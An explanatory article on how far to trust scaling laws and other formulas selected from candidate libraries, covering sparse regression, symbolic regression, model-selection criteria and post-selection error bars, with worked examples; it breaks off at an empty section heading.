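# How far to trust simple laws selected from candidate libraries to describe neural network behaviour

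## What it means to describe a network by a simple law

Researchers often summarise their measurements of a neural network in a short formula. The best known are scaling laws, which give a language model's loss (its average error in predicting the next piece of text) as a function of the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Other formulas relate a model's behaviour to how hard it was trained, or approximate the whole function from a trained network's inputs to its outputs. Few of these formulas are derived from theory. Researchers usually try several candidates, keep the one that fits best, and then use the same data again to estimate its parameters and their error bars. Statisticians and physicists were debating how far to trust formulas found this way well before anyone trained a large network.

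A typical case comes from OpenEuroLLM, a European project that builds open language models. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained networks of six sizes, from 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on 6 to 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They held out the largest size as a test and fitted formulas to the lowest loss from each remaining combination of size and data, a few dozen points in all. The standard formula, $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, adds to a floor $E$ one term that shrinks as the number of parameters $N$ grows and one that shrinks as the number of tokens $D$ grows. This formula fit poorly at the extremes. They decided against adding a product of the two terms because it would have helped only with a negative coefficient, which could make the predicted loss rise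 as a model grew. Instead they chose a form from *Skaling* (2026), by Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, which raises the sum of the two shrinking terms to a power $k$. On the 1.7-billion-parameter networks, its typical error was 0.0056, compared with 0.0174 for the standard formula.

The published exponent $\alpha$ is 0.28 ± 0.05 under the standard form and 0.49 ± 0.03 under the chosen one. Much of this difference comes from notation. In the chosen form the outer power multiplies the exponent, so with plentiful data the loss above the floor falls as $N^{-\alpha k}$, and $0.49 \times 0.41$ is about 0.20. The floor $E$ has the same meaning in both formulas, the loss of an infinitely large network with unlimited data, but it is 1.42 ± 0.25 under the standard form and 1.03 ± 0.09 under the chosen one. That difference is more than four times the error bar on the chosen form's value. Each error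 bar comes from refitting one formula at a time, so neither includes uncertainty about which formula to use.

A smaller fit from the same work illustrates the procedure. The team wanted the best learning rate (how large a step training takes at each update) for a given $N$, $D$ and batch size $b$ (how much text goes into each update). They started with a constant and seven terms: the logarithms of the three quantities, the three products of pairs, and the product of all three. Such a list is a *candidate library*, the set of terms or whole functional forms from which a search may build a law. They fitted all eight terms to 186 observations, judged two indistinguishable from zero, and refitted without them. Using the data to decide which terms to keep is *selection*, and the result is a *selected law*, where "law" just means a short formula for a measured quantity. Its *support* is the set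 of terms it keeps, here six counting the constant. Its *coefficients* are the numbers that multiply those terms, such as −0.53 for $\log N$.

A *residual* is the difference between a measurement and the formula's value at that point. *Noise* is the part of a measurement that would change if someone repeated the same work. Residuals contain both noise and the formula's error, and a pattern in them reveals the error. In the OpenEuroLLM data, the standard form's residuals rose with $D$ for small networks and fell with $D$ for large ones, a pattern that noise alone would not produce.

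Researchers sometimes list their candidate functions explicitly, but more often they do not. *PySINDy* (2020), by de Silva, Champion and colleagues, is a software package for finding equations of motion in measurements. Its library consists of polynomials unless the user chooses other functions, and the program sets most of the coefficients to zero. *Predictable Scale* (2025) searched combinations of identity, logarithm and power functions for a new scaling law and kept the combination with the smallest misfit. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling papers, found that the form of a law may instead come from intuition, earlier results, existing code or the data at hand. The data can also influence which functions go into an explicit library. The OpenEuroLLM team chose logarithms after seeing that the plots looked straight.

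### Where the noise comes from

A random seed sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training text. Ajroldi and colleagues trained their smallest network five times with different seeds and found that the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0027. High learning rates or small batches made the seed effect up to three times as large. Testing on a finite set of texts also adds noise, but only 0.0006 with 204,800 test sequences. If large networks are about as noisy as small ones, the chosen formula's error on the test networks was roughly twice the seed noise, and the standard formula's error was more than six times the seed noise.

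*Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on benchmark scores, distinguishes variation due to the seed, variation due to data order, and variation between saved checkpoints of the same run. Because retraining a large model many times is too expensive, it proposes measuring the variation among the last few checkpoints instead.

Poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that a researcher picks before training, almost always raise a network's loss above what good tuning would reach, so averaging more badly tuned runs does not remove the error. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to networks of 4 to 34 million parameters while varying how many settings they tried at each size. No law was visible with 4 settings, an imprecise one appeared with 64, and it became accurate only with 256. Good settings were also rarer for small networks,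 with 7.9% coming close to the best loss at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. A careless search therefore inflates the losses of small networks most, which would make a fitted curve look too steep.

More data would help with some of this, but each data point requires training a network. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 at 4 million, if data grow in proportion to model size. Samples are therefore small and consist mostly of small networks. Among papers that reported the number of points, Li and colleagues found fits that used from 4 points to several hundred, with most using fewer than 50.

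### Reading an error bar

Suppose the five repeats of the smallest OpenEuroLLM network had an average loss of 3.500 (an invented figure) and the spread of 0.0027 that the team measured. An average of five runs varies less than a single run by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, so its standard error is about 0.0012. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a rule that, over many repetitions of the experiment, should capture the true value 95% of the time. For five runs with bell-shaped noise, the rule is the average plus or minus 2.78 standard errors, which here gives 3.4966 to 3.5034. *Coverage* is the share of repetitions in which the interval actually contains the true value. The usual multiplier of 1.96 standard errors suits large samples. With five runs its coverage is only 88%, although most people would still call the result a 95% interval.

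If a formula predicts a loss of 3.505 for this network, the *p-value* is the probability of getting an average at least as far from 3.505 as the observed one, assuming the prediction is exactly right. Here it is about 0.014. It is not the probability that the formula is right. The calculation also assumes that the formula was chosen before the results of the five runs were known. If those results helped select the formula, the calculation does not apply.

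An interval also reflects only the sources of variation that researchers included when computing it. The OpenEuroLLM team computed its error bars with a bootstrap, drawing runs at random with replacement from its own collection, refitting the formula, and repeating this 1,000 times. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) does the same with 200 draws and reports the middle 95% of the results. The 95% interval in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) instead comes from 30 refits to identical data, with only the starting points of the numerical search changing, so it measures how reliably the search finds the best fit and excludes noise in the losses. Bootstraps can also miss variation. By default, every OpenEuroLLM run shares one seed and one stream of text, so a shift common to all runs with that seed would not show up in the resampled fits.

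### Five claims

People who publish a selected law may be claiming any of five things, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Summary: the formula reproduces the data that produced it.
2. Interpolation: it predicts new cases inside the range of those data.
3. Extrapolation: it predicts cases outside that range.
4. Form: its terms and coefficients are the right ones.
5. Mechanism: it states why the data come out as they do.

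A goodness-of-fit figure measures how well a formula summarises the data it was fitted to. The OpenEuroLLM formula for the best batch size, when the learning rate is tuned along with it, accounts for 93.6% of the variance in the points used to fit it. Such a figure cannot establish interpolation, because an extra term never worsens a least-squares fit to the same data, and a formula with as many free coefficients as there are points can pass through all of them, noise included. The field sometimes treats a good fit as evidence for stronger claims. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) describes goodness of fit as the means of validating the "correctness" of a fitted curve, which uses evidence for claim 1 to support claim 4.

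Testing how well a law interpolates requires held-out runs. Videau and colleagues held out runs from a grid of 134 training runs, and the standard form predicted those inside the grid with an average error of 0.81%, which is accurate enough for most purposes. On three runs at about ten times the grid's largest compute, the same fit had an error of 5.17%. Inside the grid, data points on both sides constrain the curve, but formulas that differ only slightly there can diverge widely outside it. The form with the outer power did much better on those three runs (0.70%), though on a second, larger collection of runs the two forms had similar errors at the far end (2.31% and 2.46%).

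Even after one formula is chosen, versions of it that fit the data equally well can give very different forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and looked for versions of the standard law that fitted at least as well as the one found by the usual procedure. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in the data, these versions differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a forecast band that widens with distance from the data, but the band is valid only if the assumed floor and power law are correct.

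Extrapolation sometimes works very well. According to the Marin Community's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the group registered a forecast for its largest run in advance, using 300 times less compute than the run, and came within 0.2% of the final loss. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports that five later models trained on particle-physics data, at up to 113 times the compute of any model used in the fit, all landed within 1% of the predicted loss. These are serious tests because nobody could have adjusted the formula to fit results that did not exist yet.

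Forecasts still do not test whether a law has the right form. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted two formulas to runs of up to 4 billion parameters and used them to predict larger ones. The average error was 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a quadratic in the logarithms. Hardly anyone would propose the quadratic as the true law, because if extrapolated far enough it either turns upward or falls below any floor, yet it forecast better. Good forecasts need not even come from a formula. *Meta Models* (2026) used a general-purpose learned predictor to correct the standard law's residuals. On seven held-out runs from Marin's suite, its average error was 0.0093, compared with 0.0182 for Marin's own forecast and 0.149 for the standard law alone.

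A claim about a law's form needs a direct test of that form, and Videau and colleagues ran one on the larger collection. If the loss is a sum of one term in $N$ and another in $D$, the benefit of extra data cannot depend on the size of the network, whatever the exponents. They estimated that dependence as the mixed derivative $\partial^2 L/\partial N\,\partial D$ and found it non-zero across the grid and mostly negative. The standard form therefore has the wrong structure there, even though it explained 99.5% of the variance in held-back runs inside the range. But ruling out one form does not establish its replacement. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) considered six alternatives to its chosen law on 76 losses. Resampling did not rank the candidates consistently, and the paper states that its selection is no evidence that the form is uniquely correct.

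Coefficients can mislead in the same way. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, but in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study put the power near 0.5. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) started from the Chinchilla law and recovered a value close to 0.73 by using only small models and leaving the embedding parameters (the network's table of token representations) out of the count. Kaplan's exponent described only the small-model part of a curve whose exponent changes with scale, and it was based on a different parameter count from Chinchilla's.

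Inferring mechanism is harder still, because a coefficient can be correct without identifying a cause. In the OpenEuroLLM work, the best learning rate rose with the amount of training data when the team tuned learning rate and batch size together (exponent +0.09), but fell when they held batch size fixed (−0.24). Both effects passed their significance tests. The likely explanation is that more data favours larger batches, and larger batches favour higher learning rates. Combining the fitted exponents gives $-0.24 + 0.80 \times 0.46 \approx +0.13$, which matches the +0.09 in sign but not in size. Anyone who read either exponent as the effect of data on learning rate would make wrong predictions if they treated batch size differently. Fitted constants also depend on the rest of the training recipe, as *Practical Scaling Laws* acknowledges by reporting its own only for a fixed recipe.

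Physicists have proposed a mechanism for scaling laws. According to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and fundamental physics, natural data varies in many directions, and the amount of variation in each direction falls off as a power law. Passing the data through a network's nonlinear features extends that power law to more directions. As a result, in the limit of large networks and large datasets, the loss follows a power law in both network size and dataset size. An explanation like this can be tested in a way that a fitted curve cannot, by training on data with a different fall-off and checking whether the exponent of the loss changes by the calculated amount.

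## How a formula is chosen from a library

The OpenEuroLLM team's learning-rate fit, which began with eight terms and ended with six, is a small case of *sparse regression*: regression that sets some or most coefficients to zero and so selects a few terms from a library. The best-known version is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, designed for finding equations of motion. It assumes that a system's rate of change is a sum of a few library terms, and it works as follows:

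1. Measure the state $x$ of the system at many times.
2. Estimate its rate of change $\dot x$ at each of those times.
3. Evaluate every library function at every measurement. This gives a matrix $\Theta$ with one row per measurement and one column per term.
4. Find the coefficients $\xi$ for which $\Theta\xi$ comes closest to $\dot x$ in least squares.
5. Set to zero every coefficient whose size is below a threshold $\lambda$.
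6. Refit the remaining terms, and repeat steps 5 and 6 until no coefficient falls below the threshold.

A system with several variables needs one such regression for each variable. De Silva and colleagues simulated the Lorenz equations, a chaotic three-variable model of convection, in which the second variable follows $\dot y = 28x - y - xz$. From 5,000 noise-free points, their package returned $\dot y = 27.992x - 0.999y - 1.000xz$. With a cruder estimate of the derivatives, a larger library and a different solver, it still found the right terms, but the coefficient of $y$ was −1.212 instead of −1.

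Noise does the most harm in step 2. The simplest estimate of the speed at a given moment takes the positions just before and just after it and divides their difference by the time between them. If each position has an error of $\sigma$ and the measurements are $h$ apart, the speed has an error of $\sigma/(\sqrt2\,h)$. With measurements 0.01 seconds apart, a position error of 0.01 cm becomes a speed error of about 0.7 cm per second, and measuring more often makes the speed error larger.

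### One pass by hand

Suppose a bead drifts along a channel at a speed of $2x - 0.5x^2$ cm per second, where $x$ is its position in centimetres. A researcher who does not know this measures the speed at five positions, with some noise, and tries the library $1, x, x^2$:

$$\Theta=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&1\\1&2&4\\1&3&9\\1&4&16\end{pmatrix},\qquad \dot x=\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\1.4\\2.1\\1.5\\-0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

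Least squares gives $0.046 + 1.999x - 0.507x^2$. A threshold of 0.1 removes the constant, and refitting the other two terms gives $2.038x - 0.515x^2$. Both coefficients exceed the threshold in magnitude, so the procedure stops. It has selected the correct terms, and their coefficients are within 3% of the true values.

With a threshold of 0.6, the first pass deletes $x^2$ along with the constant, leaving only $x$. The refit therefore fits a straight line through zero to a curve that rises and falls, and the best slope is 0.323. This is also below 0.6, so the second pass deletes $x$. The selected law then has no terms and predicts that the bead never moves.

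The procedure cannot undo a deletion. Zhang and Schaeffer (2018), in *On the Convergence of the SINDy Algorithm*, proved that each support lies inside the one before it, so the procedure stops after at most as many steps as the library has terms. They also proved that, if the library matrix is scaled to have norm one, it ends at a local minimum of

$$\|\Theta\xi-\dot x\|^2+\lambda^2\times(\text{number of terms kept}).$$

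A local minimum means only that no small change to the coefficients would lower this score. The empty law above is a local minimum with a score of 8.64. The correct two-term law scores 0.75 at the same threshold, but the procedure had already discarded it.

The selected law also depends on the units. If the researcher records the same data in millimetres, the first fit becomes $0.457 + 1.999x - 0.051x^2$. The threshold of 0.1 now keeps the spurious constant and deletes the $x^2$ term, which belongs in the law. The refit gives $10.6 - 0.03x$, the next pass deletes $x$, and the selected law is a constant speed of 10 mm per second. No threshold selects the right terms in these units, because the $x^2$ coefficient is smaller in magnitude than the constant.

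*A toolkit for data-driven discovery of governing equations in high-noise regimes* (Delahunt and Kutz, 2021) describes the same problem for a variable that stays near 10. The coefficient of $x^2$ then needs to be only a tenth as large as that of $x$ to have the same effect, so thresholding deletes $x^2$ first. Dividing each column by its length makes the proportions between the coefficients the same in any unit. In the bead example, the rescaled coefficients are about 0.10, 10.9 and 9.5 in centimetres and ten times as large in millimetres, so the constant is clearly the smallest in both. The threshold still has to change with the unit of speed, since a threshold of 0.6 would delete the constant in centimetres but keep it in millimetres. Delahunt and Kutz warn that normalising can create the opposite bias, because it treats $x^2$ the same as $x$ although the actual coefficient of $x^2$ is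 smaller and, in noisy data, less stable. To correct early mistakes, they simulate the model after each deletion and restore the term if the simulated motion matches the measurements less well.

Nobody knows the right threshold in advance, so Brunton and colleagues suggest trying many values, plotting accuracy against the number of terms, and looking for the bend in the curve. They also suggest checking against held-back data. This gives the researcher a list of candidate laws, and the researcher then needs a rule for choosing among them.

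### The lasso and the weak form

The lasso replaces deletion with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. It minimises

$$\|\Theta\xi-\dot x\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|\xi_j|.$$

When the columns have unit length and are uncorrelated, the lasso moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/2$, stopping at zero. With $\lambda = 0.6$, coefficients of 2.0 and 0.2 become 1.7 and 0. This removes the small term but leaves the large one too small, so de Silva and colleagues' package refits the remaining terms without a penalty. Every local minimum of the lasso's objective is also a global minimum, so the order of deletion no longer matters. The choice of units still matters, because the penalty adds up the sizes of the raw coefficients, which depend on the units.

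The *weak form* deals with the noisy derivatives. It multiplies both sides of the equation of motion by a smooth test function $\varphi(t)$ that is zero at both ends of a time interval, and integrates. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from the data to the test function:

$$-\int_a^b\varphi'(t)\,x(t)\,dt=\sum_j\xi_j\int_a^b\varphi(t)\,\theta_j(x(t))\,dt.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the $j$-th library function. The researcher knows $\varphi'$ exactly, so they don't have to differentiate a noisy measurement. Each test function supplies one row of a new regression, and the thresholding works as before. *Weak SINDy* (2020) points out that setting $\varphi = 1$ gives an older integral version, which compares the total change in $x$ with the integrated library terms.

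Integrating against test functions brings new settings to choose. A common test function is $(t-a)^p(b-t)^q$, and *From STLS to Projection-based Dictionary Selection in Sparse Regression for System Identification* (2025) lists the two powers, the number of test functions and the width of the interval as settings. According to *Fourier Weak SINDy* (2026), the shape of the test functions strongly affects the result. *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026) says that users of Weak SINDy must also supply a grid of thresholds, and proposes generating them from the fitted coefficients instead. Integration does not remove all the effects of noise. If $x$ is measured with zero-mean random error of variance $\sigma^2$, the square of the measurement exceeds $x^2$ by $\sigma^2$ on average, however many points go into the integral.

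### Searching over whole expressions

All these methods require the formula to be a weighted sum of known functions. The standard scaling law doesn't qualify, because its exponents are unknown. *Symbolic regression* can find such laws because it searches over whole expressions built from variables, constants and operators. Programs store each expression as a tree. The tree for $E + A\cdot N^{c}$ has seven nodes, with three operations at the branching points and $E$, $A$, $N$ and $c$ at the tips.

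The usual search method is genetic programming, which imitates evolution. The program keeps a population of formula trees, alters them at random by changing an operation, adding a term or replacing a branch, fits the constants, and breeds from the trees that do well. Some newer systems have a language model propose the formulas. Aldeia's *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) lists hard-to-fit constants and needlessly long expressions among the method's long-standing problems. Badly fitted constants make a correct form look like a bad one, and a long wrong form can fit better than a short correct one.

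Programs usually return a list, called a *Pareto front*, of the best formula at each level of complexity. A formula enters the list only if it fits better than every simpler one. *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman-α Forest Emulator* (Behmer, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example with 18 formulas. The simplest has one node and a loss of 31.7, and the longest has 20 nodes and a loss of 0.0024.

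Behmer and colleagues studied the Lyman-alpha forest, the absorption lines that hydrogen between the galaxies leaves in the light of distant quasars. Simulating it takes a lot of computation, so cosmologists use an emulator, a statistical model trained on a few dozen simulations that predicts the outcome from eleven physical parameters. The team fitted formulas to the emulator's dependence on each parameter separately. From each front, they chose the formula with the lowest loss and also the "knee", which they defined as the simplest acceptable formula with a loss within 10% of the lowest. The two choices differed for eight of the eleven parameters.

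For the parameter that sets the size of density fluctuations in the early universe, the formulas chosen by the two rules differed by a single node. The parameter is squared in the lowest-loss formula but enters the knee formula linearly to leading order. Anyone who treats the formula's form as a finding about the emulator would therefore reach a different conclusion under each rule. The choice of rule mattered much less for predicting slopes. After the team added slope errors to the loss, formulas for the same nine parameters passed its test of slope accuracy under both rules.

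The acceptability filter was also a choice. It rejected formulas with any constant above 100 in absolute value, and one lowest-loss formula contained the constants 1601.11 and −1598.32. It also rejected formulas that did not depend on the parameter they were supposed to describe. Six of the eleven fits had this problem in an earlier, shorter search that used only squared error. Even repeating a search with the same random seed could give a different front, because the program ran on several processor cores.

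A related rule picks the "elbow", where one more node brings the largest improvement. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, tested PySR, a popular program whose default settings use a rule of this kind, on data consisting of the constant 31 plus noise. PySR returned a formula more complicated than a constant for every combination of sample size and noise level. A constant is the simplest formula, so it sits at the end of the front and can never be an elbow. A researcher using this rule will always find some dependence on the inputs, even if there is none.

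### Criteria that put a price on complexity

Statisticians prefer to add a penalty for complexity to the misfit and minimise the total. Most criteria start from the *likelihood* $\hat L$, the probability density of the data under the fitted formula. For bell-shaped noise of unknown size, $-2\ln\hat L$ equals $n\ln(\mathrm{RSS}/n)$ plus a constant, where $n$ is the number of points and RSS is the sum of squared residuals. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is designed to select formulas that predict well, and adds 2 to $-2\ln\hat L$ for each fitted parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) comes from approximating the probability of the data under a formula, averaged over its possible parameter values. It adds $\ln n$ per parameter, which is a larger penalty than AIC's when there are more than seven points.

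In the bead example, adding the constant back to the two-term law lowers $-2\ln\hat L$ by 0.38. The penalty for the extra term is 2 under AIC and $\ln 5 = 1.61$ under BIC, so the law without the constant scores better on both.

The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle selects the formula that gives the shortest total description of the data, consisting of the formula, its constants and the residuals. Length is measured in nats, units of 1.44 bits. Unlike AIC and BIC, MDL penalises the operations in a formula as well as its parameters.

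Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026) compared these rules in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, using seven known functions, each with 100 data points and noise equal to 10% of the function's spread. For each function, they made 100 altered versions that fitted the noisy data better than the true formula did, then checked how far down each rule's ranking the true formula appeared.

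| Criterion | Quantity to minimise | Average rank of true formula | Best and worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDL | $-\ln\hat L+\omega\ln u-\frac p2\ln3+\sum_j\ln c_j+\sum_i\left[\frac12\ln I_{ii}+\ln\lvert\hat\theta_i\rvert\right]$ | 5.1 | 2, 8 |
| BIC | $-2\ln\hat L+p\ln n$ | 6.0 | 2, 11 |
| AICc | $\mathrm{AIC}+\frac{2p(p+1)}{n-p-1}$ | 7.4 | 4, 12 |
| AIC | $-2\ln\hat L+2p$ | 8.9 | 4, 15 |
| In-sample error | $\mathrm{MSE}+\frac2n\sum_i\mathrm{cov}(y_i,\hat\mu_i)$ | 31.7 | 7, 74 |
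| Training error | $\mathrm{MSE}$ | 61.7 | 21, 91 |

In these formulas, $p$ is the number of fitted parameters $\hat\theta_i$, $\omega$ the number of nodes, $u$ the number of distinct symbols, $c_j$ any fixed constants, and $I_{ii}$ a measure of how precisely the data determine each parameter. MSE is the mean squared residual. AICc is AIC with a correction for small samples, which matters for scaling data. The in-sample error adds an estimate of how closely the predictions $\hat\mu_i$ follow the noise in the data $y_i$.

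Penalising complexity clearly helps, since ranking by fit alone placed the true formula behind some sixty others on average. Yet no criterion ranked it first for any of the seven functions. The test was made harder by including only rivals that fit better than the true formula, but easier by giving most of the criteria the exact noise level, which a researcher would normally have to estimate. Soltani and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison on 20 real data sets in which no criterion was reliable. Criteria that stressed accuracy tended to overfit, and those that stressed simplicity tended to underfit.

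### Correlated terms

Sometimes the trouble lies in the data and no criterion can fix it. If two library terms rise and fall together over the measurements, each can stand in for the other. Bao and Kutz (2025), in *Information theory and discriminative sampling for model discovery*, analyse this with the Fisher information matrix, which for a linear library and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$I=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Theta^{\mathsf T}\Theta.$$

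Each eigenvalue of this matrix measures how precisely the data determine one combination of coefficients. The standard error of that combination is at least one over the square root of the eigenvalue. The *condition number* $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and a problem with a large $\kappa$ is ill-conditioned.

Take a system whose true law is $\dot x = x$, with measurements at $x = 9$, 10 and 11, noise of size 1 in $\dot x$, and a library of $x$ and $x^2/10$. Both columns stay close to 10, and

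$$I=\begin{pmatrix}302&306\\306&312\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are about 613 and 0.97, so $\kappa$ is about 630. The large eigenvalue corresponds roughly to the sum of the two coefficients, and the small one to their difference. With each combination scaled to unit length, the standard error is about 0.04 for the sum and about 1 for the difference. In 24% of repeated experiments, the false term would get the larger coefficient, and a threshold between the two coefficients would then delete the true term and keep the false one.

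Taking three measurements at 0, 10 and 20 with the same noise lowers $\kappa$ to 119 and the chance of this reversal to less than 1 in 1,000. Bao and Kutz give a rule that the chance of selecting a false term is proportional to $\kappa\sigma$ divided by the smallest true coefficient. Here $\kappa$ fell by a factor of five but the chance fell by a factor of about 300, so the rule is best used only to predict whether the chance will rise or fall.

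Their main remedy, also used here, is to collect data where the terms behave differently. Another is to drop one of two correlated terms from the library, which makes the fit stable but means that the researcher, rather than the data, decides which term to keep. De Silva and colleagues advise starting with a small library, since each added term tends to make the problem worse conditioned. For networks, the danger is greatest when researchers scale everything together. If every network trains on 20 tokens per parameter, then $\ln D = \ln N + \ln 20$, and no regression that includes a constant can separate the effect of $\ln D$ from that of $\ln N$.

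Correlation also makes it harder to judge whether a search has succeeded. Delahunt and Kutz note that a selected law can lack some of the true terms and still be equivalent to the true law within the noise. They developed a way to rewrite a selected law in the equivalent form closest to the true one. This helps in scoring methods on test problems, but it requires knowing the true law.

### The noise limit

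Even with well-chosen data, enough noise makes the true formula impossible to identify. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, worked out roughly where this happens. They give each formula $m$ a probability of being the true one, given the data $D$:

$$p(m\mid D)=\frac{e^{-\mathcal H(m)}}{Z},\qquad \mathcal H(m)\approx\tfrac12\mathrm{BIC}(m)-\ln p(m).$$

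Here $p(m)$ is the formula's *prior* probability, assigned before seeing the data, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The prior is based on how often each operation appears in a collection of existing formulas, so it gives shorter expressions higher probability. $\mathcal H$ is again a description length, and the formula with the smallest $\mathcal H$ is the most probable.

As noise grows, the true formula's advantage in fit shrinks while its cost in complexity stays nearly the same. At some point a constant has the shorter description. Setting the two description lengths equal gives the noise level at which this happens:

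$$s=\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{e^{c/N}-1}},\qquad c=2\Delta+(k-1)\ln N.$$

In this equation, $N$ is the number of data points, $\delta$ is the spread of the true formula's values over the data, $k$ is its number of parameters, and $\Delta$ is its extra complexity in nats under the prior. For a formula with four parameters and $\Delta = 15$, the limit is 0.6 times the spread with 30 points and 1.35 times with 100. More data always raise the limit, so enough data can overcome any finite noise.

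Above this noise level, no method can reliably identify the true formula from the data alone, because a simpler formula describes the data more compactly. The actual limit may be lower, since some formula other than the constant could become more probable than the true one at a lower noise level. In one set of simulations with 100 points, the true formula was always the most probable when the noise was below about 0.6, and almost never when it exceeded 2. Predictions were about as accurate as the noise allowed when the noise was low or high, and fell furthest short of that limit in between. At high noise the selected formula was wrong, but its error was small compared with the noise, so testing its predictions on new data would not have revealed the mistake.

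Losses from trained networks are far less noisy than this, and a scaling law is easy to tell from a constant. It is harder to choose between two formulas that give nearly the same values. The same equation applies if $\delta$ is the typical gap between the two formulas and $k-1$ is replaced by the difference in their numbers of parameters. With 40 points, and a true formula that has one more parameter and is 3 nats more complex, the noise limit is 1.9 times the gap. At the seed noise of 0.0027 that the OpenEuroLLM team measured, this criterion would select the simpler, false formula whenever the two differ by less than about 0.0014 in loss.

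### Keeping many formulas

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo conclude that researchers should often keep more than one formula. If nine of ten formulas have descriptions one nat longer than the best, the best one has a probability of only $1/(1+9e^{-1})$, or 23%, and reporting it alone leaves out formulas with a combined probability of 77%. They propose sampling many formulas in proportion to their probabilities and averaging the predictions. When noise is low, the leading formulas are all close to the true one, so averaging changes little. Near the noise limit, formulas that describe the data in quite different ways have similar probabilities, and Guimerà and Sales-Pardo write that this is usual with real data.

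The case for this method rests partly on a theorem that no other method does better on average if the true formula is drawn at random from the prior. That condition is hard to defend, because the prior reflects how often operations such as square roots appear in existing formulas, which has no obvious bearing on how a network's loss behaves. The method's proponents answer that the prior is at least explicit and that its influence fades as data accumulate, though it may not fade much with only a few dozen training runs. The calculation also assumes that the true formula is among the candidates and that errors are independent and normally distributed.

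Averaging also has a practical drawback, because the average of many formulas is not a short formula. A researcher who wants to make a claim about the form of the law can instead add the probabilities of all the formulas that contain a given term. If the best of those ten formulas and two of the others include the product of $N$ and $D$, that term has a probability of 40%, even though the best formula contains it.

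## Error bars after the data have chosen the formula

In a library of 20 terms unrelated to the measurements, at least one will usually look significant. Suppose the terms are uncorrelated and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, dividing its estimated coefficient by the standard error and keeping the term if this ratio, $z$, lies beyond ±1.96. Each term fails with probability 0.95, so all 20 fail in $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of experiments, and at least one passes in the other 64%. The largest $|z|$ of the 20 has a median of about 2.12, so a researcher who calculates the usual p-value for that term will typically get about 0.034 from noise alone. To limit the chance of any false discovery to 5%, the researcher must raise the threshold for $|z|$ to 3.02.

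Selection also exaggerates the coefficients of terms that do belong in the law, especially terms that barely make it into the formula. If a term's true coefficient equals one standard error, its estimate passes the threshold of 1.96 standard errors only when noise pushes it that far, about 17% of the time. The estimates that pass average 2.45 times the true value, and the usual 95% intervals around them contain the true value only 84% of the time. A term whose true coefficient is four standard errors passes 98% of the time, and the estimates that pass are only about 1% too large on average.

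The OpenEuroLLM team's learning-rate fit went through this kind of selection. In *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016) describe dropping the insignificant terms and refitting the rest as common practice, and warn that the resulting p-values can't be trusted. How much the selection distorts the p-values depends on how far the surviving terms cleared the significance threshold.

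### Why nobody can simply recalculate the error bar

The error bar could be based on how much an estimate varies when selection is part of the procedure, but that variation depends on coefficients that nobody knows.

Suppose two library terms, $v$ and $w$, have a correlation of 0.8. A researcher wants the coefficient of $v$ and drops $w$ if its coefficient fails the 5% test. If the true coefficient of $w$ is zero, the usual interval for $v$ has 95% coverage after $w$ is dropped. If the true coefficient of $w$ is twice its standard error, the researcher still drops $w$ 48% of the time. The coefficient of $v$ then absorbs part of the effect of $w$, and the usual interval contains the true coefficient of $v$ in only 24% of those cases. The data can't estimate the coefficient of $w$ precisely enough to tell the researcher whether the 95% or the 24% figure applies.

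With more data, the standard error shrinks and the test reliably detects the old coefficient of $w$, but some smaller coefficient is now two standard errors from zero and causes the same failure. Leeb and Pötscher (2006) proved a general version of this in *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?*. For any one set of true coefficients, one can easily construct an estimate of the post-selection distribution that converges to the right answer as the sample grows. But at every large sample size, that estimate is off by at least a fixed amount, with at least a fixed probability, for some other set of true coefficients. The coefficients that cause this problem can lie within a distance proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ of each other, which is too close to tell apart with $n$ data points.

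Their proof covers sequences of significance tests, thresholding and AIC, and they expect the result to hold for most if not all selection procedures. It also covers estimates that use random numbers, so no bootstrap can avoid this result. *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?* (2007) extends the result to the distribution averaged over every formula the selection might have returned. These are worst-case results, so an error bar may still be reliable when every coefficient is either zero or far above the threshold, but a researcher can rarely be sure that this is the case.

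### What the coefficient refers to

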